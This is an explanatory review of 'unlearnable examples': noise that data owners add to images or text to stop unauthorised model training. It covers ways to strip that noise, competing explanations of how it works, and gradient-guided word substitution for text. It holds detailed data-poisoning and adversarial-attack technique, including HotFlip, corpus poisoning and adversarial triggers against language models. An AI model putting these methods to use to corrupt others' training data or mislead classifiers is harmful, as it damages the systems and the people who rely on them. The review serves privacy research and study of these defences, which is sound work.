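A trainer can also try to remove the noise before training. The simplest ways are JPEG compression, conversion to greyscale, and reducing the number of brightness levels. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that each of these works on some kinds of noise and not on others, and that JPEG compression strong enough to help also degrades the images.

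Yu and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns an image into a compact code and the other rebuilds the image from that code. A penalty during training limits how much information the code can hold, so some of the image is lost. They found that the noise tends to be lost first. At the same picture quality, a classifier trained on the rebuilt images did better than one trained on JPEG-compressed images.

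By their explanation, the more effective the noise, the larger the information penalty for keeping it in the code, which is bad for the data owner. For a feature whose average value differs between two classes, let r be half the distance between the averages divided by the spread within each class. Noise protects well when r is large, because it then separates the classes cleanly. But the information penalty on such a feature, once rescaled, lies between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²), so it rises with r.

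The full method adds a component that estimates the noise from the image's code and label, so that the trainer can subtract it. The trainer runs the process twice and needs no clean images. Yu and colleagues report 90% accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84% for the best earlier countermeasures. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, within four percentage points of training on clean data.

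Other countermeasures exploit particular weaknesses of the noise. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) introduces a method that finds the directions in the data that best predict the labels linearly and removes them before training. The method brought accuracy above 80% on seven of eleven protected datasets, using a fraction of the compute of adversarial training. It works best on class-wise noise, which Mixup hardly affects, so a trainer who does not know which kind of noise the images carry could try both methods.

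*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) uses the fact that networks learn some real content early in training and only later come to rely on the noise. Its method monitors training for this change and adjusts each layer's learning rate to prevent it. Huang and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they added protected CIFAR-10 ships to CIFAR-100. The network classified 60% of clean ships correctly early in training but later lost this ability.

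Some cleaning methods need clean images. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, and tunes it on unprotected data that the trainer has gathered. Yu and colleagues call this impractical because it takes so much clean data. The 2023 paper argues that owners will almost never protect everything, so there will be some clean data to collect. According to *BridgePure* (2024), a few leaked pairs of the same picture with and without protection can be enough to train a cleaning model. Anybody who can run the protection software on their own photographs can make such pairs.

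### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Until recently, nearly all tests used networks trained from random starting parameters. In practice, a trainer is more likely to download a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, and most text classifiers now also start from a pretrained model. Two studies from 2026 show that starting from a pretrained network is enough to remove much of the protection, even if the trainer doesn't suspect that the images have been altered.

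Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on protected images, with every layer free to change. They tried six existing kinds of noise and one of their own, BAIT. The figures for Huang and colleagues' noise and for BAIT were:

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Error-minimising noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 61.8% | 14.4% |
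| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 55.5% | 20.8% |
| SVHN | 91.0% | 37.6% | 14.4% |

On CIFAR-100 the original noise did nothing at all. It held up better on SVHN, perhaps because house numbers have little in common with the photographs in ImageNet, so that the pretrained network has less relevant knowledge to fall back on. (The 84.1% for unaltered CIFAR-10 images is lower than the 95% that networks reach from scratch, so the 61.8% is closer to a full recovery than it looks.)

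To check that pretraining was responsible, Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the network's pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on clean images dropped at each stage and the protection came back. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. In a network that starts from random values, protected images move the parameters very little. In the pretrained network, protected images moved the parameters about as much as clean images did. The pretrained network already had features for telling a bird from a truck, and training continued to improve them.

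Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate did little to fix this for Huang and colleagues' method, reducing accuracy from 61.8% to 59.8%.

BAIT uses one noise pattern per class, and each pattern has to be strong enough to outweigh what a pretrained network has already learned. Error-minimising noise for trucks helps a network to label a picture of a truck as a truck, which a pretrained network can do without help. BAIT instead adds the truck pattern to a picture of a bird and adjusts the pattern until the network labels the picture "truck". In each round, the algorithm makes a trial copy of the surrogate, trains it for one step on images with their correct labels and patterns, and improves the patterns against this copy. The wrong labels used to adjust the patterns start with the class that the network most easily confuses with the right one and end with the least similar class.

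BAIT also withstood Mixup (21.1% accuracy) and JPEG compression at all but the lowest quality. It did not solve the problem of partial protection. With 90% of CIFAR-10 protected, accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 67.6% when training on the clean tenth alone.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied fine-tuning with some pretrained layers *frozen*, meaning left unchanged, which is a common way to save computation. A ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, reached 18.5% accuracy when trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise. It reached 43.2% when the last two blocks were pretrained and frozen, and 64.9% when the first two were. For one other kind of noise, freezing the first two blocks raised accuracy from 13.9% to 79.3%.

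The early layers matter most. Wang and colleagues found that pretrained, frozen early layers gave almost identical outputs for a clean image and the same image plus noise, with a similarity above 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). Most of the energy in natural photographs is in broad shapes and gradual changes of brightness, and ImageNet pretraining tunes the early layers to respond to these. The noise is mainly finer detail, so very little of it reaches the later layers that are still learning. When they pretrained a network in a way that made its early layers even more selective, accuracy on images with error-minimising noise rose as high as 80.6%.

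Noise computed on the same pretrained weights that the trainer used brought accuracy down to 28%. When the trainer used different weights, such as another published version trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 45% or more. The owner rarely knows the trainer's weights, so 45% is the more realistic figure.

Their own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, makes the noise look more like natural image content to the early layers. The owner measures how a frozen reference network's early features vary together on clean images. While computing the noise, the owner adds a penalty to the surrogate's loss when its early features on the noised images depart from these statistics. Against an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers, this limited CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 65.2% for error-minimising noise and 50.4% for Fu and colleagues' robust noise. It protected the images less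 well with the more selective early layers, where accuracy was between 45% and 55%.

It is hard to say which repair is better, because the two studies did not test each other's methods and they trained their models differently. Both studies did test a third method, the generator of Liu, Wang and Gao, and its results show how much the training setup matters. It held a fully trainable ResNet-18 to 23.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but accuracy reached 55.3% when Wang and colleagues froze the early layers. It also failed when Li, Xu and colleagues switched from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, which reached 71.4%.

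## Does the noise work because there is nothing to learn, or because it is a shortcut?

Huang and colleagues say their noise works because it leaves a network with nothing to learn. When the loss on a picture is close to zero, the gradient is also close to zero, so the picture hardly changes the network's parameters however often the trainer uses it.

The protected pictures have a loss close to zero only on the surrogate. On the trainer's untrained network, the loss is about 2.3 with ten classes, so every protected picture produces a large gradient at first. The loss falls almost to zero during training, so the network must be learning something from these pictures.

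The rival explanation is that the network learns the noise as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. The usual example is a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when a cow stands somewhere else. On this view, the noise on the bird pictures works like the grass. The network learns that a certain faint pattern means "bird", so it gets its training examples right but cannot recognise a bird that lacks the pattern.

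Huang and colleagues partly accept this. They agree that class-wise noise works through its link with the label, and apply the nothing-to-learn explanation to sample-wise noise, where they see no explicit link. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Case | If there is nothing to learn | If the noise is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising noise | It should fail, because a high loss gives large gradients | It can work if the noise depends on the label in a regular way |
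| Noise made without any model | It should do no better than random noise, because nothing has lowered the loss | It can work if the pattern is easy to learn and goes with the label |
| Some images protected, the rest clean | Protected images should neither help nor harm | Protected images may help slightly or do harm |

The last case is the weakest test, since both explanations allow accuracy close to what the clean images give on their own.

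### Noise that raises the loss

Huang and colleagues found that sample-wise error-maximising noise did not stop a network from learning, which is what their explanation predicts. A few months later, Fowl and colleagues used the same kind of noise, dataset and budget (8/255), and a ResNet-18 reached 6.25% accuracy, compared with 94.56% after clean training.

Neither paper explains why the results conflict, but the noise in the second experiment was much stronger. Huang and colleagues used 20 PGD steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for random cropping and flipping when they computed the gradients. Accuracy was 76.4% with a one-step method, 16.5% with 50 steps and 9.9% with 100. The number of steps may not fully explain the conflict, because 50 steps already greatly reduced accuracy. Fowl and colleagues also found that noise that simply raises the loss is unstable. Some of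 their runs protected the data much less well than others, and the figures they report come from one of the better runs.

Noise that pushes every picture of a class towards the same wrong class worked more consistently than untargeted noise. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.45%, while untargeted noise cut it only to 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted noise pushes most pictures towards a few classes, so the noise doesn't predict the label well.

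The networks had something to learn. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the noised training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean originals. That is worse than guessing, and a network that had learned nothing would do about as well as guessing.

Fowl and colleagues looked at the trained network's mistakes to find out what it had learned. If the noise had pushed pictures of dogs towards "cat", the network labelled clean pictures of cats "dog". It had picked up real cat features from the noise and attached them to the label "dog". They then relabelled each noised picture with the class the noise had pushed it towards and trained again. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to about 76%. As a control, they trained on photographs of house numbers labelled by the network that had made the noise. This gave only about 30%, so most of the useful information was in the noised pictures.

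This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that protection needs a low loss, but it does not establish how error-*minimising* noise works, since the two kinds of noise could work differently.

### What the noise has in common

Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021). (This is a different Yu from the one whose group built the autoencoder for cleaning images.) They isolated the noise by subtracting the clean images from the altered ones, gave each noise pattern the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the noise. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of the input values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. If a linear classifier can label every example correctly, the data are *linearly separable*.

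The classifier could fit only 49.9% of its training examples on clean CIFAR-10 images, but it fitted 100% on error-minimising noise. It fitted 91.5% on error-maximising noise, or 100% when that noise had a fixed target class, and 100% on two other kinds of noise. Sample-wise error-minimising noise is therefore linked to the label in a very simple way, even though no two images share a pattern.

Huang and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in their class-wise noise. They trained networks on partly protected data, then added another class's noise to clean test pictures. When at least 80% of the training data had carried noise, the networks assigned most of these pictures to the class of the added noise. With error-maximising noise, protecting 20% of the data was enough. Huang and colleagues suggest that pictures with a high loss have more influence on training, so the network memorises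 their noise better, which supports their own account of gradients.

Yu and colleagues then made noise without any network or any pictures:

1. For each class, pick a different corner of a many-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner that belongs to its class. The point is a short list of numbers.
3. Turn each number into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels and put the blocks together into a pattern the size of the image.
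4. Scale the pattern down to an average change of about 6/255 and add it to the image.

Every image gets its own noise, and the noise is linearly separable because points near different corners are easy to tell apart. A ResNet-18 trained on the noised images reached 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.9% for error-minimising noise, so the protection was stronger. The method took under three seconds on one processor core, while error-minimising noise took about an hour on a graphics processor. It also worked on Huang and colleagues' face-recognition task, where the network recognised the 50 protected people 13.6% of the time, compared with about 16% for error-minimising noise.

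Nothing in this procedure lowers a loss, so the result supports the shortcut explanation. Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for protection, but one of their experiments contradicts this. When they left out step 3 and gave every pixel its own number, the noise was still separable, yet the trained networks did well on clean images. Random cropping and flipping probably scrambled the fine pattern but not the blocks. A shortcut has to be easy to learn for the network and training routine that the trainer actually uses.

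Another experiment tests whether the network can learn once the shortcut is removed. It uses the method from *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, which deletes the directions in the images that best predict the labels linearly. With class-wise error-minimising noise, this raised accuracy from 14.5% to 90.0%, compared with 90.2% for clean images put through the same process. The images therefore still contained useful content, and the shortcut had kept the network from learning it. For sample-wise noise, accuracy rose only from 24.6% to 65.2%, so its shortcut is harder to separate from the picture.

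### A shortcut that is not linear

In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) designed noise to exploit a weakness of *convolutional* networks, which include most image networks. These networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the few pixels under it. A pattern that one filter can detect should therefore be very easy for them to learn.

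In *autoregressive* noise, a fixed rule computes each value from its neighbours. In an invented example, rule A makes each number in a row twice the one before it minus the one before that, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7. Rule B makes each number the average of the previous two, which gives 1, 3, 2, 2.5. A filter for rule A computes 2 × (second) − (first) − (third) for each group of three. On the first row the result is always 0, because 6 − 1 − 5 = 0 and 10 − 3 − 7 = 0. On the second row it is 3 and then −1.5. The filter gives 0 on every row that follows rule A, whatever numbers the row starts with.

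The real noise works the same way in two dimensions. Each class has its own rules, one for each colour, and each rule computes the ninth value in a 3-by-3 window from the other eight. Because each pattern starts from random numbers, every image gets different noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, with no training, and the network identified the rules perfectly.

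The owner can make this noise without a surrogate, gradients or a dataset. With an average change of roughly 4.6 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.75%. The same ten sets of rules also protected two other ten-class datasets. Under Mixup, accuracy was 11.4%, compared with 43.4% for error-minimising noise of the same size.

This noise is not linearly separable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports that a linear classifier could fit only 39.6% of the noise patterns, compared with 53.9% of clean images. So the linear separability that Yu and colleagues describe is common among these methods but not necessary. The noises share a looser property, which is that some network can learn them quickly. The choice of network matters a great deal. In later tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*,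 autoregressive noise cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.5% to 17.4%, but a three-layer network without convolutions scored 62.0% with the noise and 62.1% without it.

### Mixing in clean images

Several groups trained networks on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, both alone and together with the other nine tenths, which had protective noise added. Yu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise and their own block-patterned noise, Fowl and colleagues tested error-maximising noise, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise.

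| Noise on the other 90% | Clean tenth alone | Clean tenth plus protected images |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 82.6% | 85.2% |
| Error-maximising | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| Random blocks | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| Autoregressive | 81.0% | 76.1% |

The first three kinds of noise let the network learn a little from the protected images. Autoregressive noise lowered its accuracy, and the drop was larger when only 5% of the images were clean, from 75.0% to 62.7%. If the network had learned nothing from the protected images, its accuracy would not have changed. But the effects are small for most kinds of noise, and a rough version of the nothing-to-learn explanation would still predict them fairly well.

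### What the network learns besides the noise

A strong version of the shortcut explanation is that the network learns the noise and nothing else. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* tests this by separating a network's features from its final decision. The last layer of a classifier turns a list of features into a score for each class. The experiment trained a ResNet-18 on protected images, saved it after every pass through the data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned only noise, their features would be no better than those of an untrained network, which reached 36.0%. These are the best results over all the saved versions:

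| Noise on the training images | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 36.0% |
| Error-maximising | 70.0% |
| One random pattern per class | 66.8% |
| Autoregressive | 58.7% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 39.6% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 34.1% |

For most of these kinds of noise, the network had learned a good deal about the real content, even though it did badly on clean test images. Low test accuracy therefore does not prove that a model holds no usable information about the data, which matters for privacy. What the network learned is less useful for getting around the protection, because in Fowl and colleagues' experiments 5,000 clean images were enough to train a network from scratch to 82.3% accuracy. A trainer who had that many clean images would do better to ignore the protected ones.

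Error-minimising noise comes closest to leaving nothing to learn. The two explanations may describe successive stages of training. The network learns the noise first because it is easy. The loss is then near zero and the gradients are tiny, so little pushes the network towards the content. How much content it learns would therefore depend on how long the noise takes to learn. This account fits the random class-wise patterns, which Huang and colleagues found took about 15 passes to suppress learning and left useful features behind. It also fits an earlier finding, cited by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, that noise does more harm when networks learn it faster. It does not fit error-maximising noise, where the features kept improving throughout training because the noise consists of real features under the wrong labels.

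### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues look for one quantity that covers all these cases. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For two quantities Z and Z′ it is

I(Z, Z′) = ∫∫ p(z, z′) ln [ p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′)) ] dz dz′

where p(z, z′) is the probability density of the two values occurring together. If they are independent, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. Here Z is the list of features that a network computes from a clean image, and Z′ is the list for the same image with noise. A high value means that the features of the noised image still depend closely on those of the clean one.

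This is hard to calculate for lists of hundreds of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 pairs of random directions, estimate the mutual information for each pair of single numbers, and average the results. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they found:

| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.1% | 0.675 |
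| Error-minimising | 24.2% | 0.640 |
| Error-maximising | 11.2% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive | 17.4% | 0.562 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own noise | 9.95% | 0.497 |

Every effective noise lowered the mutual information more than random noise did. Zhu and colleagues ranked ten kinds of noise by how much each reduced accuracy and by how much each reduced mutual information, and the rank correlation was 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). Linear separability was a much weaker predictor of the loss of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.03 when they measured it on the noise and 0.28 when they measured it on the noised images.

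That comparison slightly favours their measure, because the ten methods include random noise, which the separability figures leave out. On the same nine methods, the published numbers give a correlation of 0.70. One of the nine is Zhu and colleagues' own method, which they designed to reduce mutual information, and without it the correlation is 0.57. This is still better than separability, but eight methods are a small sample.

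They also object that if the noise were a linear shortcut, it should fool a linear classifier, and it mostly doesn't. Training on images with error-minimising noise reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 39.1% to 32.1%, while a ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 70 points. Mutual information fell by about twice as much in the ResNet-18 as in the linear model, and the drop generally grew with network depth.

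Their theoretical argument is weaker. Under some assumptions about how features are distributed, they prove that the error on clean data is at most a sum that includes −4 I(Z, Z′). Lower mutual information therefore raises this upper limit, but the error itself need not rise.

The measure also does not track accuracy under adversarial training. Error-minimising noise lowered the mutual information by 0.072 in ordinary training and 0.073 in adversarial training, but it reduced accuracy by 70 points in ordinary training and only half a point in adversarial training. Part of the discrepancy arises because random noise also lowers the measure more under adversarial training (by 0.052 instead of 0.038).

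So mutual information summarises the effect of many kinds of noise better than linear separability does, but it is closer to a description than a cause. A network that has learned to respond to the noise will, almost by definition, produce different features for the clean and noised versions of a picture. This doesn't explain why the network responds to the noise, and the shortcut explanation is still the most plausible.

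Zhu and colleagues prove that the upper bound on mutual information is lower when the features of noised images in the same class lie close together, so their method alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise to pull those features together. The resulting noise was stronger. Against adversarial training at a radius of 6/255, it held accuracy to 45.6%, while accuracy stayed at 76% or higher with every other method they tested. Strong JPEG compression and other cleaning methods still brought accuracy back above 80%.

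### Whether the owner needs a gradient

If the noise worked only by removing the gradient, the owner would need a surrogate close enough to the trainer's model that a low loss on one meant a low loss on the other. If the noise works as a shortcut, the owner only needs a pattern that correlates with the label and that the trainer's model will learn before it learns the content. The owner can find such a pattern by following a surrogate's gradient, but Yu and colleagues' blocks and the autoregressive rules show that, for images, there are other ways.

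Those methods replace the gradient with knowledge of how image networks learn. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose their rules to suit convolutional filters, and Yu and colleagues needed blocks that would survive cropping. A pattern chosen with less care may work on one network and not another. One random pattern per class held a ResNet-18 to 18.5% accuracy but left a VGG-19 at 82.0% and an EfficientNet at 86.9%. Even for images, then, the gradient has advantages: a gradient search finds suitable patterns without anyone having to understand the network, and error-minimising noise left fewer useful features behind than the hand-designed kinds.

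The model's earlier training matters too. A shortcut for a pretrained network has to be easier to use than what the network already knows.

Language models also learn shortcuts. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which large language models used single words such as "not" to predict a negative label instead of relying on the sentence's meaning. A text owner might therefore be able to create a shortcut by inserting a word or symbol associated with the label, without computing any gradients.

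## Why can the noise not simply be added to text, and what takes its place?

The image method changes each pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A text classifier also has gradients, but words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts.

### Words have no small changes

A program stores each word or token as its number in a language model's vocabulary list. A network can read this number as a *one-hot vector*, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all the others. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) points out that these vectors do not allow tiny changes. For example, a vector with 0.97 for "good" and 0.03 for "great" would not stand for any word.

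The model uses the one-hot vector to look up an embedding in a table. Embeddings are decimal numbers, so noise can be computed for them, but the embeddings of different words lie far apart. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the gaps in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. For each token, it found the nearest other token and recorded the largest difference between any two matching numbers in their embeddings. The median difference was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030, while the paper's noise budget was only 0.001 to 0.002 per number. Noise of that size cannot turn any token into another. For a pixel, a budget of 8/255 covers up to 17 brightness levels, all of them valid.

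### A noised embedding cannot be published

If the owner ran projected gradient descent on the embeddings despite the gaps, the result would be a list of vectors, but a website accepts only characters. The trainer's crawler collects those characters, and the trainer's model looks up its own embeddings for them. Miyato and colleagues added noise to embeddings to make text classifiers more accurate. They offered the method only as a training aid because, they noted, a noised embedding matches no word and an outsider presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

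Replacing each noised vector with the nearest real token can erase the noise. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* with Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They computed noise for the embeddings of texts from six tasks and rounded each vector to the closest token, and every token came back unchanged. In another of their tests, loss-raising noise on the embeddings cut the model's average score from 53.2 to 32.3. Noise can therefore have a large effect inside the model and still be lost when the embeddings are turned back into text.

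*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proves that infinitely many vectors round to each word under any measure of distance. These vectors form a region around the word, and noise changes the text only if it pushes a vector out of that region.

Larger noise does change some words. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried to stop companies from training a copy of a language model on its written reasoning. One of their methods ran gradient steps on the embeddings of that reasoning, limited how much each number could change, and then rounded the result to the nearest tokens. This made the copies less accurate, but it took a lot of computation and worked less well than asking another language model to rewrite the text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019)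 also tried projected gradient descent and found that a search over real words reached a good result faster.

Rounding causes another problem when tokens are pieces of words. If the owner replaces one token and publishes the resulting text, the tokeniser may split it differently, so the model receives tokens the owner did not choose. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted their text back to characters and re-tokenised it after each replacement. Changed splits rarely caused them trouble, because they edited only a few tokens and knew which tokeniser the model used. A data owner, however, does not know which tokeniser the trainer will use.

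### Limiting the change does not preserve the meaning

The perturbation budget for images limits, at least roughly, what a viewer will notice, but no limit on the changes made to a text similarly restricts how much its meaning changes.

Changing even one word can make a sentence ungrammatical. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li and colleagues) gives the example of "I love you" becoming "I the you". A replacement that fits the grammar can be worse. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which describes a method for misleading text classifiers, notes that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the opinion, so a reviewer who protected her writing this way would publish the opposite of what she thinks.

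Limiting the distance between embeddings doesn't solve this either. Words that occur in similar sentences tend to have similar embeddings, and opposites often occur in similar sentences. In one of Miyato and colleagues' classifiers, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" by *cosine similarity*, ahead of "excellent". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and for "good" and "bad" it was about 0.64. Training the classifier to resist noise moved "bad" down to nineteenth place, but the similarity was still about 0.54.

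A misspelling may be the closest thing text has to a faint change. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed single letters in news articles to mislead a classifier that processes text letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. People sorted the altered articles almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5%. Inside the classifier, however, the change was larger, and one wrong letter often moved a word's representation closer to those of unrelated words. A model with a fixed list of whole words replaces any spelling not on the list with a single "unknown" vector.

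### A sentence has few places to edit

Noise on an image works through the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes, which a sentence does not allow. Li and colleagues tested their method on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that average 19 words. They represented each word as an embedding of 300 numbers, so the model receives an average sentence as 5,700 numbers, more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. But the owner of the text cannot adjust these numbers separately, because choosing a word sets 300 of them at once.

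With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 570,000 ways to replace one word in a 19-word sentence. If several words may change, there are soon too many combinations to try them all. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, a paper on tricking search systems, calculate that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10^135 passages of 30 tokens.

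Owners who publish pictures with text therefore need two different procedures. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) protect such pairs from companies that fine-tune models on images and language. They use projected gradient descent to compute faint noise for the picture, but they have to insert a short phrase into the text. Both changes lower the same training loss.

### Searching among real words

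Li and colleagues kept Huang and colleagues' alternating procedure, replacing only the gradient steps on the input with a search for the best word substitution. The search is based on HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues designed for the opposite purpose of raising the loss of a trained classifier.

The slow way to find the best substitution would be to insert every possible word at every position and measure the loss each time. HotFlip estimates the results from a single gradient calculation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the text. Replacing the old word w with a new word s moves the embedding from e_w to e_s. If the loss changed in a straight line along the way, the change would be

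ΔL ≈ (e_s − e_w) · g

The dot stands for the *inner product*, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. We get g for every position by running the text through the surrogate once and computing the gradients once. After that, each substitution takes only a few hundred multiplications.

The estimate avoids the rounding problem because it starts at a real word and covers only substitutions of other real words, so any substitution chosen can be published as is.

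For each text, Li and colleagues' search works as follows:

1. Run the surrogate on the text and compute the gradient of the loss at every word position.
2. Give each combination of a position and a new word a score, which is the inner product of the new word's embedding with the gradient at that position. One matrix multiplication produces all the scores.
3. Sort the combinations from the lowest score to the highest.
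4. Go down the list and take the first combination that satisfies the constraints.

The main constraint is that the old and new words must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, a threshold Li and colleagues took from earlier research on how to mislead text classifiers. The search changes only one word per text, and when the data are passages with questions and answers, it does not change the words of the answer.

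The surrogate then trains on the edited texts before the next search. Li and colleagues use 30 training steps for text classification and 10 for question answering. The procedure stops when the surrogate stops improving on clean test data, whereas the image method stops at a set training error rate.

### A worked example with three words

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The old word has the embedding (0.1, 0.3), and the gradient at its position is (−0.5, 0.2). The loss will therefore fall if the first number goes up or the second goes down. There are three candidate replacements, with invented numbers:

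| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Cosine similarity to the old word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.44 | 0.42 |
| B | (0.2, 0.8) | +0.05 | 0.997 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.2) | +0.23 | 0.14 |

Candidate A moves the embedding by (0.8, −0.2). The inner product with the gradient is 0.8 × (−0.5) + (−0.2) × 0.2 = −0.44, by far the best predicted change in the loss. But A fails the similarity test, because its similarity of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.5. B passes easily but would probably raise the loss slightly. C fails the test and would also raise the loss.

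The only permitted replacement at this position therefore makes things worse. If no other position had a better one, Li and colleagues' search would still choose B, because step 4 does not check that the predicted change is a reduction. Such a choice is less likely with a real sentence, which has many more positions and thousands of candidates.

The example also shows a weakness of cosine similarity. B and C are both at a distance of 0.51 from the old word, but their similarity scores are 0.997 and 0.14. The test compares only the directions of the two embeddings, so a word can pass even if its embedding is much longer than the old word's.

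Li and colleagues saw the same conflict with real words, between preserving meaning and making the text unlearnable. With the threshold at 0.5, the search replaced "charming" with "award-winning". Raising the threshold to 0.9 produced "lovely", which is much closer in meaning. But the stricter test made the search much slower, because it rejected most of the best-scoring candidates, and the resulting edits had little effect.

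Even at 0.5, the test does not guarantee a sensible sentence. In one SST2 review praising a film, the procedure changed "humor and lightness" to "humor and commander-in-chief". Li and colleagues kept the similarity test for SST2, so the replacement presumably passed it.

Stricter rules leave few usable substitutions. For replacing whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required a similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and did not allow changes to common words such as "the". They misled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A data owner should find more usable substitutions than this, because lowering a classifier's loss a little is easier than flipping its decision. The owner still has to trade off preserving the meaning against lowering the loss.

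### A missing term in the formula

Li and colleagues give the score as e_s · g, leaving out the old word's term, −e_w · g. This makes no difference when comparing replacements at one position. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on misleading systems that look up documents for a language model, explains that the old word's term is then the same for every candidate.

Li and colleagues, however, rank all positions together, and the old word's term differs between positions. Suppose that at one position the inner product with the gradient is −0.60 for the old word and −0.50 for its best permitted replacement. At another position, it is +0.20 for the old word and −0.10 for the replacement. The first substitution ranks higher under the printed score because −0.50 is lower than −0.10. But the first substitution should raise the loss by 0.10, while the second should lower it by 0.30.

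The formula in *TextCloak* subtracts the old word's embedding, as do the original HotFlip method and Wallace and colleagues' version. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* reprints the score without the subtraction. Su and colleagues also leave the term out, but this does no harm because they select the best few replacements separately for each position, then measure the actual loss for all of them. If Li and colleagues' code follows their printed formula, the search will sometimes have edited the wrong word.

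### How rough the estimate is

Li and colleagues compared the predicted change in loss with the actual change in three cases. In the first, the surrogate had random starting parameters. In the other two, it had already trained on texts containing a *label hint*, a symbol that reveals the label.

| Surrogate | Loss before the edit | Loss after the edit | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
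| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained with label hints, case 1 | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained with label hints, case 2 | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimate was in the right direction each time but too small, by a factor of about 25 for the untrained surrogate and about 300 and 11 in the other two cases. Li and colleagues report that the direction was generally right in their experiments.

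The search only needs the estimate to put the candidates in the right order, so it would still work if every prediction were too small by the same factor. Su and colleagues checked the order in their own setting, a model that matches search queries with passages. The estimate ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time.

These errors come from treating the loss as a straight line. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the old word, and the new word is usually farther away. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models behave strangely, limits its search to nearby tokens for this reason. Projected gradient descent on images avoids much of the problem by taking small steps, but a word substitution is a single jump. The estimate is more accurate for nearby words, but they tend to change the loss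 less.

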